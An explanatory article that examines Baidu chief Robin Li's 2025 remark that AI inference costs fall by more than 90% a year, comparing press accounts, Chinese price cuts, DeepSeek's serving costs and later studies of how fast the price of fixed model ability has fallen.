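# Robin Li's 2025 claim that AI inference costs fall by more than 90% a year

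## What did Robin Li say in Dubai, and was it a forecast?

Robin Li is the co-founder and chief executive of Baidu, the Chinese search company that makes the chatbot Ernie Bot. On 11 February 2025 he told an audience in Dubai that the cost of running large language models, the AI systems behind such chatbots, was falling by more than 90% in 12 months. People have since repeated the figure as a forecast, but in the press accounts of the talk Li never says that the rate would last.

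The World Governments Summit, a yearly meeting of ministers and executives, listed the session as "The Future We Shape: A Conversation with Robin Li". Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, shared the stage with Li. Three weeks earlier, the Chinese startup DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's leading models, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. It was also open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published its parameters, so any company could host it and compete on price. Technology shares fell, and investors began to ask whether the industry needed all the chips and data centres it was paying for. The Hong Kong news agency 經濟通 (ET Net) reported that Li faced the same question in Dubai. He made his remark about costs during that conversation.

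Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Models read and write text in tokens, which are roughly as long as a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. The list price is what a provider publicly charges per million tokens. The serving cost is what the provider spends on chips, power and staff to produce those tokens, and companies rarely disclose it. The fixed-ability price is the lowest price among available models that reach a given score on a benchmark, or standard test.

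List price, serving cost and the price of a fixed level of ability can change independently. A company can halve its list price and lose money on every token without any change in its serving cost. Or a small new model can match last year's best one, which lowers the price of that level of ability while the newest models cost as much as ever. Li spoke of "inference cost", which taken literally means serving cost, the hardest of the three for outsiders to check. But the reports don't show him specifying whose cost he meant, for which model, or at what level of ability.

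### The reported words

The closest version of Li's own sentence is in China Daily, where *No time for domestic AI to rest on laurels* (Fan, 2025) quoted him as saying that inference cost "basically can be reduced by more than 90 percent over 12 months". A day earlier, *AI needs continued investment, Baidu's Robin Li says* (Fan, 2025) had printed the same words without quotation marks.

Li's sentence is ambiguous. "Can be reduced" might describe what engineers had just achieved over the previous year, or it might equally describe what a competent company should expect to achieve in any year, including the next. "Basically" suggests that Li was rounding.

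Other reporters mostly used the past tense. Zhang's *‘Innovation Can't Be Planned,’ Baidu's Robin Li Says*, in the business outlet Yicai, reports that costs plunged by more than 90% over the past 12 months. KrASIA's *You just cannot stop investing, says Baidu's Robin Li* also describes a past fall. So does the organisers' press release, World Governments Summit's *Baidu’s Robin Li discusses AI innovation, cost efficiency, next technological leap* (2025), in which costs "have dropped by more than 90% within a year". The release is dated 10 February, a day before the session, so either the date is wrong or somebody drafted the text in advance. Either way, it is weaker evidence for Li's exact words than its official origin suggests. The Chinese sentence in 經濟通's same-day story does not settle the question, because Chinese verbs carry no tense and the phrasing fits a past fall or a general rate.

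EqualOcean's *Robin Li Discusses Innovation at World Government Summit in Dubai* (2025) differs from the other versions in reporting that inference cost "is decreasing by over 90% per year". This is a paraphrase, published two days after the talk. It describes a current rate and does not predict that the rate will continue, though it is the version most easily turned into a forecast.

A recording would settle the matter. The summit streamed its sessions, to an audience of 1.5 million according to The Circuit's *Baidu’s Li tells Dubai summit AI costs pushing China to innovate*, but the press accounts are summaries with a few quotations. A longer write-up by Asia Business Outlook reads like a rough transcript, but it is garbled. For example, it puts annual road deaths at more than a billion. It does contain "can be reduced", as China Daily's quotation does, which is some evidence that Li used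 that verb but little help otherwise. We cannot rule out from the summaries that Li said "every 12 months", which would mean he was describing a standing rate.

Judging by the available evidence, Li did not call his claim a forecast, though it is understandable that a reader would infer one. He set his figure beside Moore's law, which people use to plan for the future as much as to describe the past. In both Fan's account and 經濟通's, he also gave falling costs as a reason for optimism about where AI was going, so he presumably expected them to keep falling. But the reports give no end date and no particular model or level of ability, so it would be hard to hold him to a prediction.

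### Ninety percent against Moore's law

Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, who observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular pace. Li used the popular version, which EqualOcean gives as performance doubling and price halving every 18 months. These make most sense as alternatives, meaning a buyer gets either twice the computing for the same money or the same computing for half the money.

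A price that halves every 18 months falls by about 37% a year (2^(−12/18) ≈ 0.63), compared with more than 90% a year in Li's claim. At the Moore's law rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost about $40 after two years, compared with $1 if the price fell by 90% a year. After five years, it would cost about $10 at the Moore's law rate, a 90% fall in total, compared with a tenth of a cent at the faster rate.

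Percentage falls become misleading as they approach 100%, so it helps to also give the annual factor, which is how many times cheaper something becomes in a year. If a price falls by a fraction *p* in a year, the annual factor is 1/(1 − *p*), and the halving time in months is 12 × log 2 / log(annual factor). For a 90% fall, the factor is 10 and the halving time is 12 × 0.301, or about 3.6 months.

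| Fall in a year | Annual factor | Time to halve | A $100 task after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% (Moore's law, 18-month version) | 1.6 | 18 months | $40 |
| 50% | 2 | 12 months | $25 |
| 75% | 4 | 6 months | $6.25 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.6 months | $1 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.8 months | 25 cents |
| 99% | 100 | 1.8 months | 1 cent |

The bottom rows matter because Li's figure was "more than" 90%, which means the price falls by a factor of at least 10 each year. Falls of 95% and 99% both qualify, although after one year a 99% fall leaves the price at a fifth of what a 95% fall would. Missing 90% by ten points also makes a large difference, since an 80% fall leaves the price twice as high as a 90% fall after one year and four times as high after two.

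Moore's law describes decades of fairly regular improvement, while the figure Li compared with it covers only 12 months. Many prices fall by 90% once. A price war can cause that, as can a single good engineering idea that every competitor copies, so one steep year is weak evidence about the next. Li's comparison shows that language models were getting cheaper much faster than chips historically had, but not that they would keep doing so at a regular rate.

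### What Li used the figure for

Li was mostly making an argument about innovation and spending, and he used the 90% figure as a premise. He said that cutting costs by some percentage raises productivity by "that kind of percentage", and that this is "pretty much the nature of innovation". In Zhang's fuller quotation, Li added that it was now happening "at a rate much faster than before".

A percentage cut in cost raises output per dollar by about the same percentage only when the cut is small. A 5% cut buys about 5.3% more output for the same money, but a 90% cut buys ten times as much, a rise of 900%. Li would therefore have understated the gain if inference were a company's only expense, which it seldom is. If inference makes up 5% of what a firm spends on a job, making it 90% cheaper cuts the total by 4.5%, because the people, software and premises cost the same as before.

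Fan also reports Li's claim that hundreds of thousands of business customers had used language models to get the same results at a tenth of the previous cost. This saving is easy to confuse with the 90% fall in inference cost, but it compares doing a job with a language model to doing it the old way, so the claim could be true even if token prices had never changed.

Li attributed the savings to scarcity, saying that limits on computing power had driven Chinese companies to find cheaper methods, according to a Reuters story carried by The Standard. Reuters later corrected the story to remove a reference to US chip sanctions from his remarks, so that part of the explanation should not be attributed to him, although Zhang also took him to be alluding to restrictions on China's access to chips. In the World Governments Summit's account, he disputed the idea that geopolitics alone explained Chinese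 thrift. His counterexample was ride-hailing, a business in which Baidu runs the driverless taxi service Apollo Go. Fares in China are so low that a robotaxi has to be cheap to be viable. If scarcity and low prices caused the savings, the pressure to economise would persist beyond February 2025. That gives some support to the idea of further falls in cost, but does not guarantee another tenfold drop.

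Even with a 90% drop in costs, Li said, "you just cannot stop investing". He argued that building a model smarter than everyone else's takes more computing power, and that a company might find a shortcut that trains a model for $6 million only after it has spent billions learning which way to go. But the $6 million is a training cost, while the 90% drop is in the cost of inference, and cheaper inference alone does not show whether the next enormous training run will pay for itself.

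KrASIA reported that Li also warned that investment on this scale would not be sustainable unless somebody built applications that returned ten times as much, and said the world was still looking for such a "superapp". Baidu sells access to its own models, and *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) described its early lead in China as under threat from Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Li therefore had reason to present falling costs as progress and continued spending as unavoidable. That is a reason to check his number against prices, though it does not make the number wrong.

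### Three claims to test

Li's sentence supports at least three different claims, and a price list that confirms one of them may have no bearing on the others.

The most modest claim is that inference became more than 90% cheaper over the 12 months before the speech. Most of the reporters understood him this way. Comparing list prices from early 2024 and early 2025 largely tests this claim, although a list price can fall without any change in what the provider spends.

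A stronger claim is that the price of a given level of ability would continue to fall by more than 90% a year after February 2025. One can test this by comparing the price of the cheapest model that reaches a chosen benchmark score with the price of the cheapest model that reaches it a year later. The score has to stay the same. Otherwise the price may fall or rise only because people are buying worse or better models.

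The strongest claim is that what users pay would keep falling that fast. Many users move to each new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at the time, rather than staying at a fixed level of ability, and reasoning models use more tokens on each task. If the price per token falls by 90% and a company uses 20 times as many tokens, its bill doubles.

Li has since taken up the complaint about rising bills himself. *百度要建AI“新工厂”* (2026), published on the finance portal 东方财富网, reports that at Baidu's annual conference on 12 November 2026 he asked why companies' spending on tokens kept growing while their revenue and profits did not. He answered that they had bought the new motor without redesigning the factory around it. Five days later, according to AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026), he told a business summit in Shenzhen that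 fears of an AI bubble could come true if heavy investment failed to raise companies' profits. Both remarks are consistent with what he said in Dubai, since a bill depends on the number of tokens as well as their price.

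## What was the 90% figure based on?

Li cited no data for his figure in any of the press accounts, and the World Governments Summit release gives no source either. But by mid-February 2025 he could have based it on several developments. Chinese companies had cut their list prices sharply the previous May, Baidu had been announcing large cuts in its own serving costs since 2023, and well-known people in Silicon Valley were saying that AI became ten times cheaper every year. The prices below date from that period and are no longer current.

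### The Chinese price war

On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, which ranked among the best Chinese models. It cost 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens (the text a user sends) and 2 yuan per million output tokens (the text the model writes). Baidu was charging 120 yuan per million tokens for ERNIE 4.0 at the time, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*. Competitors responded within days.

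| Date | Model | Old price (yuan per million input tokens) | New price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | new model | 1 | |
| 11 May 2024 | GLM-3-Turbo (Zhipu AI) | 5 | 1 | −80% |
| 15 May 2024 | Doubao Pro (ByteDance) | newly announced | 0.8 | |
| 21 May 2024 | Qwen-Long (Alibaba) | 20 | 0.5 | −97.5% |
| 21 May 2024 | ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite (Baidu) | paid | free | −100% |
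| 9 February 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 2 | +100% |

Lim (2024) reported in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* that ByteDance claimed its price was 99% below the industry average for business customers. But the cuts were uneven. Baidu made two lightweight models free, but not ERNIE 4.0, and the startup 01.AI refused to cut its prices and kept its newest model at 20 yuan.

DeepSeek launched V3 in December 2024 at V2's prices as a temporary offer. On 9 February 2025, two days before Li spoke, V3's input price doubled and its output price rose from 2 yuan to 8, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek-V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025). Even 8 yuan was 93% less than Baidu had charged for ERNIE 4.0 the previous May. A customer who switched from ERNIE 4.0 to V3 would therefore have saved about as much as Li described, even though existing DeepSeek customers would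 have been paying more.

R1 cost more than V3, at $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens. OpenAI's comparable model, o1, cost $60 per million output tokens, so R1 was 96% cheaper. But this compares two companies' prices at one time and does not show how fast prices were falling.

The estimate closest to Li's in place and period came from Goldman Sachs. In an interview published shortly after R1's release, its analyst Ronald Keung said that the cost of inference in China had fallen by more than 95% over the previous year. He gave no data for this, and he used prices loosely, for example by comparing a Chinese price of 14 cents per million input tokens with the price of an American reasoning model. DeepSeek charged 14 cents for V3, which was not a reasoning model, during the temporary offer. For R1, it charged that price only for input it had already processed and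 stored.

### Baidu's own figures

Baidu had already claimed faster cuts than 90% a year. In April 2023, a month after releasing ERNIE Bot, the company said it had cut inference costs to a tenth (Dong, 2023, *Chinese tech giants look to offer lower-cost AI products*). Early in 2024, Li told investors that ERNIE 3.5 cost about 1% as much to run as the March 2023 version, according to Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call, *百度 (BIDU) 2023 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. He repeated the 1% figure at a developer conference in April 2024 and said that inference performance had improved 105 times (Fan and Wang, 2024, *Ernie Bot helps Baidu double down on AI push*).

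Taken at face value, that is a hundredfold fall in about a year, which fits "more than 90 percent". But most of it happened too early to support a claim about the 12 months before February 2025. Baidu had cut costs to 1% of their starting level by early 2024, and Li was still giving the same figure on the May 2024 call, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). If all these claims share a baseline, the first tenfold saving took a month, presumably because Baidu was fixing the obvious inefficiencies of a new product. Li gave only percentages, not costs in yuan, so outsiders cannot check them.

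On the May call, Li also said Baidu's system could split a customer's query into tasks, using ERNIE 3.5 or 4.0 only for the hardest ones and smaller models for the rest. This lowers the average cost of a query even if no individual model becomes cheaper to run.

Baidu continued to cite falling costs to explain its decisions after the speech. On 13 February 2025 it announced that ERNIE Bot would be free from 1 April and suggested that "inference cost reductions" had made this possible (Lim, 2025, *Baidu shares pop after it makes ERNIE Bot, its flagship AI product*). On the earnings call five days later, Li said that customers were using ERNIE more partly because "price matters", and immediately added, "As the inference cost goes down, adoption goes up quite quickly" (Statementdog, *百度 (BIDU) 2024 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). Customers respond to what they pay, not to what Baidu spends, so Li seems to have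 used "inference cost" to include prices. He may have done the same in the Dubai speech.

### A tenfold fall was already a common claim

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a similar claim two days before Li spoke. In *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025), he wrote that the cost of using "a given level of AI" falls about tenfold every 12 months, and compared this with the 18-month version of Moore's law. Li used the same rate, period and version of the law. Li may have read Altman's essay, though the idea was common enough that he could have found it elsewhere.

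Altman was more precise than Li in one way, since "a given level of AI" specifies the price of a fixed level of ability. He also described the fall as a regular rate and expected large consequences if it continued. If Li was echoing him, it is more likely that Li also meant an ongoing rate.

Altman's example does not fit his rule very well. He wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. But according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, and GPT-4o cost $2.50 and $10 after a price cut in August 2024. GPT-4o was therefore 12 times cheaper for input and 6 times cheaper for output. Over 17 months, that is a 3.5-fold to 6-fold drop per year, well short of tenfold. Altman's figure of 150 fits GPT-4o mini, a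 smaller model that cost $0.15 and $0.60, or 200 times less than GPT-4 for input and 100 times less for output.

Guido Appenzeller, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made a better-documented estimate three months earlier. In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024) looked for the cheapest model each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. In November 2021 only GPT-3 reached that score, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached it at 6 cents, so the price had fallen by a factor of 1,000, or 10 a year. For a score of at least 83, the price had fallen by a factor of 62 since March 2023, or about 12 a year.

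This is an investor's estimate, and Andreessen Horowitz profits when people expect AI to become cheap. But Appenzeller explained his method and its weaknesses. Developers can train a model on the test questions, which makes a cheap model look more capable than it is, and he considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. He also warned that the decline might slow, and noted that o1 cost as much per output token as GPT-3 had at launch. The tenfold decline therefore applied to levels of ability that earlier models had already reached, not to the price of the best model available.

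Li's figure most likely came from the general belief that inference costs fall tenfold each year, which matches his round number, his 12-month period and his comparison with Moore's law. The Chinese price war would have made that belief easy to accept.

### Why models became cheaper to run

A provider pays for its machines by the hour, so its serving cost comes down to a division:

cost per token = cost of a machine per hour ÷ tokens the machine processes per hour

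Most of the savings come from getting more tokens out of each machine. For every token, the chips read the model's parameters (the numbers set by training) from memory and do arithmetic with them, so the simplest way to save is to use a smaller model. Appenzeller noted that a model with 1 billion parameters could outperform one with 175 billion from three years earlier, largely because developers had trained it on much more text. They pay for the extra training once and save money on every answer. Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's outputs, which is called distillation. DeepSeek (2025) expressly allowed this with R1.

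A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explains that each mixture-of-experts layer contains a group of networks, called experts, and a gating module that selects which of them will process a given token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, about 5.5%. It needs roughly as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, but the provider still needs enough memory for all 671 billion.

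Engineers can also store each number in fewer bits, so chips move less data and do simpler arithmetic. Appenzeller estimated that going from 16 bits to 4 would make a chip at least four times as productive. DeepSeek used 8 bits for its matrix multiplications, according to a summary on the personal blog yfgit2012 (2025). Using too few bits makes a model's answers worse, which limits how far engineers can reduce them.

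Conversations take up memory too. A model computes each new token from all the earlier ones, and the provider stores intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. DeepSeek's models compress it with a method called multi-head latent attention, so each machine can hold more conversations at once.

That room allows larger batches, in which the system processes many users' requests together. Reading the parameters from memory takes about as long for dozens of requests as for one, so a large batch lowers the cost of each request. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* describes how DeepSeek enlarged its batches by distributing the experts across many machines. Batching also gives popular services an advantage, since a company with few customers cannot fill a large batch.

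Finally, newer chips produce more tokens per dollar. In later tests, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — GB300 NVL72 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* put the cost of running R1 at $1.19 per million tokens on Nvidia's H100 chip and $0.08 on its newer GB300 system, with both producing 40 tokens a second per user. But better chips probably explain little of the fall in China before Li's speech. DeepSeek was still using the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules.

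Independent savings multiply, so a company that halves its serving cost in four separate ways cuts it to a sixteenth, a fall of 94%. A 90% fall in one year was therefore technically plausible without any single major invention.

### What DeepSeek spent and what it charged

On 1 March 2025, a few weeks after Li's speech, DeepSeek published its serving costs for one day in late February. It used an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800 chips each. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, they cost $87,072 for the day. The machines processed 608 billion input tokens, more than half of them from a cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*. Each machine handled about 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens per second, which implies a cost of about 6 cents per million input tokens and 30 cents per million output tokens.

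DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, about seven times its cost. If it had billed every token at R1's prices, it would have taken in $562,027, for a profit of 545% of cost, or about 85% of revenue. Baptista reported in *China's DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day* that real revenue was much lower, because the app and website were free, V3 was cheaper than R1, and developers paid less at off-peak hours. The cost is also somewhat understated. It leaves out staff and training, and DeepSeek moved machines to research at night, when demand was low, so their cost during those hours was not counted, according to The Decoder.

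R1 is a further-trained version of V3's base model and has the same size and design, so a token costs about the same to produce with either. But DeepSeek charged twice as much for R1. The table applies three of DeepSeek's price lists to that day's traffic, which cost $87,072 to serve regardless of the list used.

| Price list | Cached input, per million | Other input, per million | Output, per million | Revenue for the day | Revenue ÷ cost |
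|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, until 8 February 2025 | $0.014 | $0.14 | $0.27 | $87,000 | 1.0 |
| V3, from 9 February 2025 | $0.07 | $0.27 | $1.10 | $281,000 | 3.2 |
| R1 | $0.14 | $0.55 | $2.19 | $562,000 | 6.5 |

At V3's original prices, DeepSeek would have only just covered the rent on its chips. The price increase that followed tripled the revenue from the same traffic without changing the cost of serving it. DeepSeek (2024) had announced the new prices on 26 December, weeks before R1 made the company famous, although Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Ends Promotional API Pricing Amidst Demand Surge* attributed the increase to a surge in demand.

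### Efficiency or thinner margins?

When Alibaba cut Qwen-Long's price to one-fortieth on 21 May 2024, the cost of running the model did not fall by as much that day, and Baidu still had to pay for the chips behind its free models. In his 2024 article, Lim described deep discounts as a common way for Chinese companies to win market share. KrASIA reported that the large companies treated their models as a "storefront" for selling other cloud services. Appenzeller also listed competition between hosts of open-weight models as a cause of falling prices.

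Suppose a company sells tokens for $10 that cost it $4 to produce. It halves its cost to $2, then lowers its price to $1 to attract customers. The price has fallen by 90% but the cost by only 50%. Engineers may well halve the cost again the following year, but the company is already losing a dollar on every sale and cannot keep cutting its margin. So the more of the 2024 price falls came from lower margins, the less reason there was to expect another 90% fall in 2025.

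Baidu had a commercial interest in describing all of this as falling cost. Li told investors in May 2024 that inference would be a key driver of growth for its cloud business, and customers are more willing to build on a service they expect to become cheaper. Shareholders would also rather hear about efficiency than discounts. Baidu's cloud revenue rose by 26% in the last quarter of 2024, with wider operating margins, which is some evidence that the company was not simply selling at a loss. But the cloud business also includes ordinary computing and model training. Generative AI accounted for only 6.9% of cloud revenue in early 2024, and most of that came from training, so the wider margins show little about what Baidu earned or lost on inference.

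## How fast has the price of a fixed level of ability fallen?

In March 2025, a month after Li's speech, the research group Epoch AI published a wider study like Appenzeller's. It found that the price of a given level of ability had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level and the benchmark, with a median of 50. Even a factor of 9 is an 89% fall, so these results broadly support Li's figure for the period before he spoke. Later studies have mostly found slower falls, and most of them include reasoning models and use data from after February 2025.

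### How Epoch AI measured prices

Epoch started with a score that a well-known model had reached, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It then went through other models in order of release and kept each one that set a new low price for scoring at least that high. For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the lowest price per million tokens fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $15 that November, $6 in February 2024, 50 cents in March, 13 cents in May and 12 cents in December. Each price averages the input and output token prices, with input weighted three times as heavily as output.

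Next, Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these prices:

log₁₀(price) = *a* − *b* × (time in years)

A straight line on this scale means the price falls by the same percentage every year, and the annual factor is 10 to the power *b*. For GPT-4's level, *b* is about 1.6 and the annual factor is 40. The line starts at $53 and ends at 8 cents, but it fits the actual prices only roughly. Comparing only the first and last actual prices gives a factor of about 27 a year.

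Epoch did the same for many scores on six benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and people's preferences between chatbots. The steepest trend, a fall of about 900-fold a year, is for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond. It is based on four prices between May and December 2024, which fell from $7.50 to 12 cents. That is a 62-fold drop in seven months, and the 900-fold figure comes from extending the trend to a full year.

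Epoch found that prices fell by a median factor of 50 a year across all its data, and by 200 a year when it used only data from January 2024 onward, so prices were falling fastest just before Li spoke. Epoch warned that it was "less clear" that the faster declines would persist.

The study has several weaknesses as a guide to later prices:

- It uses list prices. Epoch found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins explained the drops, but it did not try to measure their effect.
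- It leaves out reasoning models such as R1 and o1, because their extra tokens make prices per token misleading.
- Like Appenzeller's estimate, it can be distorted by models trained or tuned for the tests. Epoch thought this had become more common since 2024.
- Only record lows count. If prices stop falling, there are no new points and the line stays as steep as before. The price of GPT-3.5's level on MMLU, the academic knowledge test Appenzeller used, reached 7 cents in October 2024 and was still there in February 2025.

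Epoch also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark, which depends on the number of tokens as well as their price, and found similar declines. The largest gap was in a trend where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the full cost fell 200-fold.

### Did prices fall by 90% in the year before the speech?

The table uses Epoch's data to test this reading of Li's claim without a fitted line. It compares the price of the cheapest listed model at each ability level on 11 February 2024 with the price of the cheapest one a year later.

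| Level of ability | Benchmark | February 2024, per million tokens | February 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | MMLU | $15 | $0.18 | 99% |
| GPT-3.5 | MMLU | $0.75 | $0.07 | 91% |
| GPT-3 | MMLU | $0.20 | $0.07 | 65% |
| GPT-4 | GPQA Diamond | $15 | $0.12 | 99% |
| GPT-4 | HumanEval (coding) | $0.75 | $0.10 | 87% |

Li's figure was too low for GPT-4's level of knowledge, about right for GPT-3.5's and too high for GPT-3's. The price of GPT-3's level had already fallen from $60 by a factor of 300 by February 2024, so the easy savings were probably gone. The coding result for GPT-4 is lower than the other two because the much cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo already matched GPT-4 on HumanEval at the start of the year.

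Some of these results depend heavily on the start and end dates. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 18-cent model in the first row, six days before Li's speech. A week earlier, the cheapest listed model at that level cost $2.19, which would make the fall 85%. On GPQA Diamond, the start date matters more. Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024 at 50 cents, and it equalled GPT-4's score. From that month, the price fell by 76%.

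Even so, a fall of about 90% is a fair summary of how the price of GPT-3.5-level or GPT-4-level ability changed that year. But these are mostly American companies' list prices, and they do not show how Baidu's serving costs changed.

### Slower falls in later studies

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of running a whole benchmark, which is the number of tokens a model uses multiplied by their price. A reasoning model with cheap tokens is expensive by this measure if it uses very many of them. The researchers recovered old prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then estimated how fast the cost fell at a constant score.

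They summarised the result as a factor of 5 to 10 a year, or a fall of 80% to 90%. The individual estimates are uncertain:

| Benchmark | Annual factor | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Li's factor of 10 is inside all three intervals, so the study does not rule it out. But the software estimate is based on 13 data points and is also consistent with no fall. The rate also varied with ability. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

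Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate technical progress from competition by looking at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of serving them because hosts compete. Costs for these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. After dividing by the improvement in chips, the researchers attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, including better training data and model design.

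In an earlier post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues argued that technical progress could continue for longer than price cuts due to competition. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying that by 3 for algorithmic progress gives a factor of about 4.5 a year, which is a 78% annual fall in the cost of inference. On these estimates, prices could fall by 90% every year only if profit margins also kept shrinking.

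The same MIT study found that running the best available model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that such costs will be a lasting burden. Jean-Stanislas Denain summarized his argument and responded to it in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

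Ord argues that reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for those outputs to get the benefit. A company can spread training costs over all its customers, but it incurs inference costs with every request. Ord also estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Denain considered the data behind that estimate thin because it came largely from reading slopes off an OpenAI chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis.

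Denain replied mainly that a high initial cost falls over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third of o4-mini's. Denain put the general trend "very roughly" at a factor of 5 to 10 a year. He said it might slow down because models below some size may never become good general agents, and because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses.

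Ord and Denain can both be right, because the cost of a fixed task can fall every year while the best available model stays expensive to run.

Some estimates show a faster fall than Denain's. On WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks, the cost of a given score halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, which is a fall by a factor of about 64 a year. GPT-4 cost about 60 cents per task, and two years later Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for about 0.14 cents. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data give factors between 33 and 146 a year. These costs reflect both the number of tokens used and their price, so including reasoning models cannot by itself explain why the MIT estimates are lower.

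Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found much slower declines. Du sorted 60 historical prices into three tiers and estimated that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, equivalent to annual falls of 47% and 36%. Flagship prices followed no clear trend.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Period | What it prices | What it holds fixed | Annual factor |
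|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2021 to early 2025 | Tokens, without reasoning models | A minimum benchmark score | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A full benchmark run | Benchmark score | 5 to 10 |
| Denain, for Epoch AI | April to December 2025 | A full benchmark run | About 27% on FrontierMath | About 5 (3 in eight months) |
| Du | 2020 to 2026 | Input tokens | Price tier | 1.6 to 1.9, flagships excluded |

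Du's estimates are low mainly because they track price tiers rather than a fixed level of ability. Economy models cost less than 50 cents per million input tokens, and flagships cost more than $5. GPT-4's level of ability first cost $30, in the flagship tier, and was available in the economy tier by early 2025. That fall of more than 98% does not appear within any tier, because the cheaper models count as economy models. The estimates are useful to someone who always buys from the same tier, but they do not test Li's claim about a given level of ability.

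The gap between Epoch's median of 50 and the MIT range of 5 to 10 is harder to explain. Gundlach and colleagues gave three reasons: they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they left out the early years of the market, and they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. The second reason is only partly convincing, since Epoch's declines were steeper from 2024 onward than before. But Epoch's data stop in February 2025, and the MIT data run nine months longer. If prices fell very quickly in 2024 and more slowly in 2025, both results could be correct.

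Researchers have not settled how fast the price has fallen. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed a rate of efficiency progress for a model of automated AI research and found that existing estimates differed by an order of magnitude.

### Have prices kept falling by 90% since February 2025?

The clearest test would be to find the cheapest later model that matches R1's or o1's score on one unchanged benchmark. At Li's pace, the cost should fall to a tenth of its starting level after 12 months and to about 1/68 after 22 months, in December 2026 (10^(22/12) ≈ 68). None of these studies reports that comparison, so the evidence for the later period is indirect.

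Denain's FrontierMath example covers only the period after the speech. The cost of reaching the same score fell by a factor of 3 in eight months, while Li's pace would require a factor of 4.6. This is one score on one benchmark, and a model cheaper than GPT-5.2 may have reached it.

The broadest evidence comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), by Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute. The paper combines thousands of benchmark scores into a single scale of ability and uses it to track list prices per token from January 2025 to July 2026. At constant ability, prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Other ways of handling errors in the scores gave central estimates between 29% and 59%. The lower estimates came from leaving out six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into training data.

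This index covers the whole market, but Zhu also measured the lowest price a buyer could pay for a model above a given level of ability. Among models above the median ability of January 2025, that price fell by 37% a year. Among those above the top quarter's threshold, it fell by 57% a year, though uncertainty in the ability scores means the fall could be anywhere from 20% to 77%. Even 77% is well below 90%. The market-wide index also did not fall between January and July 2026.

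One exception in Zhu's data is a group of 56 models with 2025 usage records from the marketplace OpenRouter. Their prices at constant ability fell by 86% a year, or 95% when the most heavily used models counted for more. Customers may therefore have seen prices fall faster than they did across all available models, at least on OpenRouter that year.

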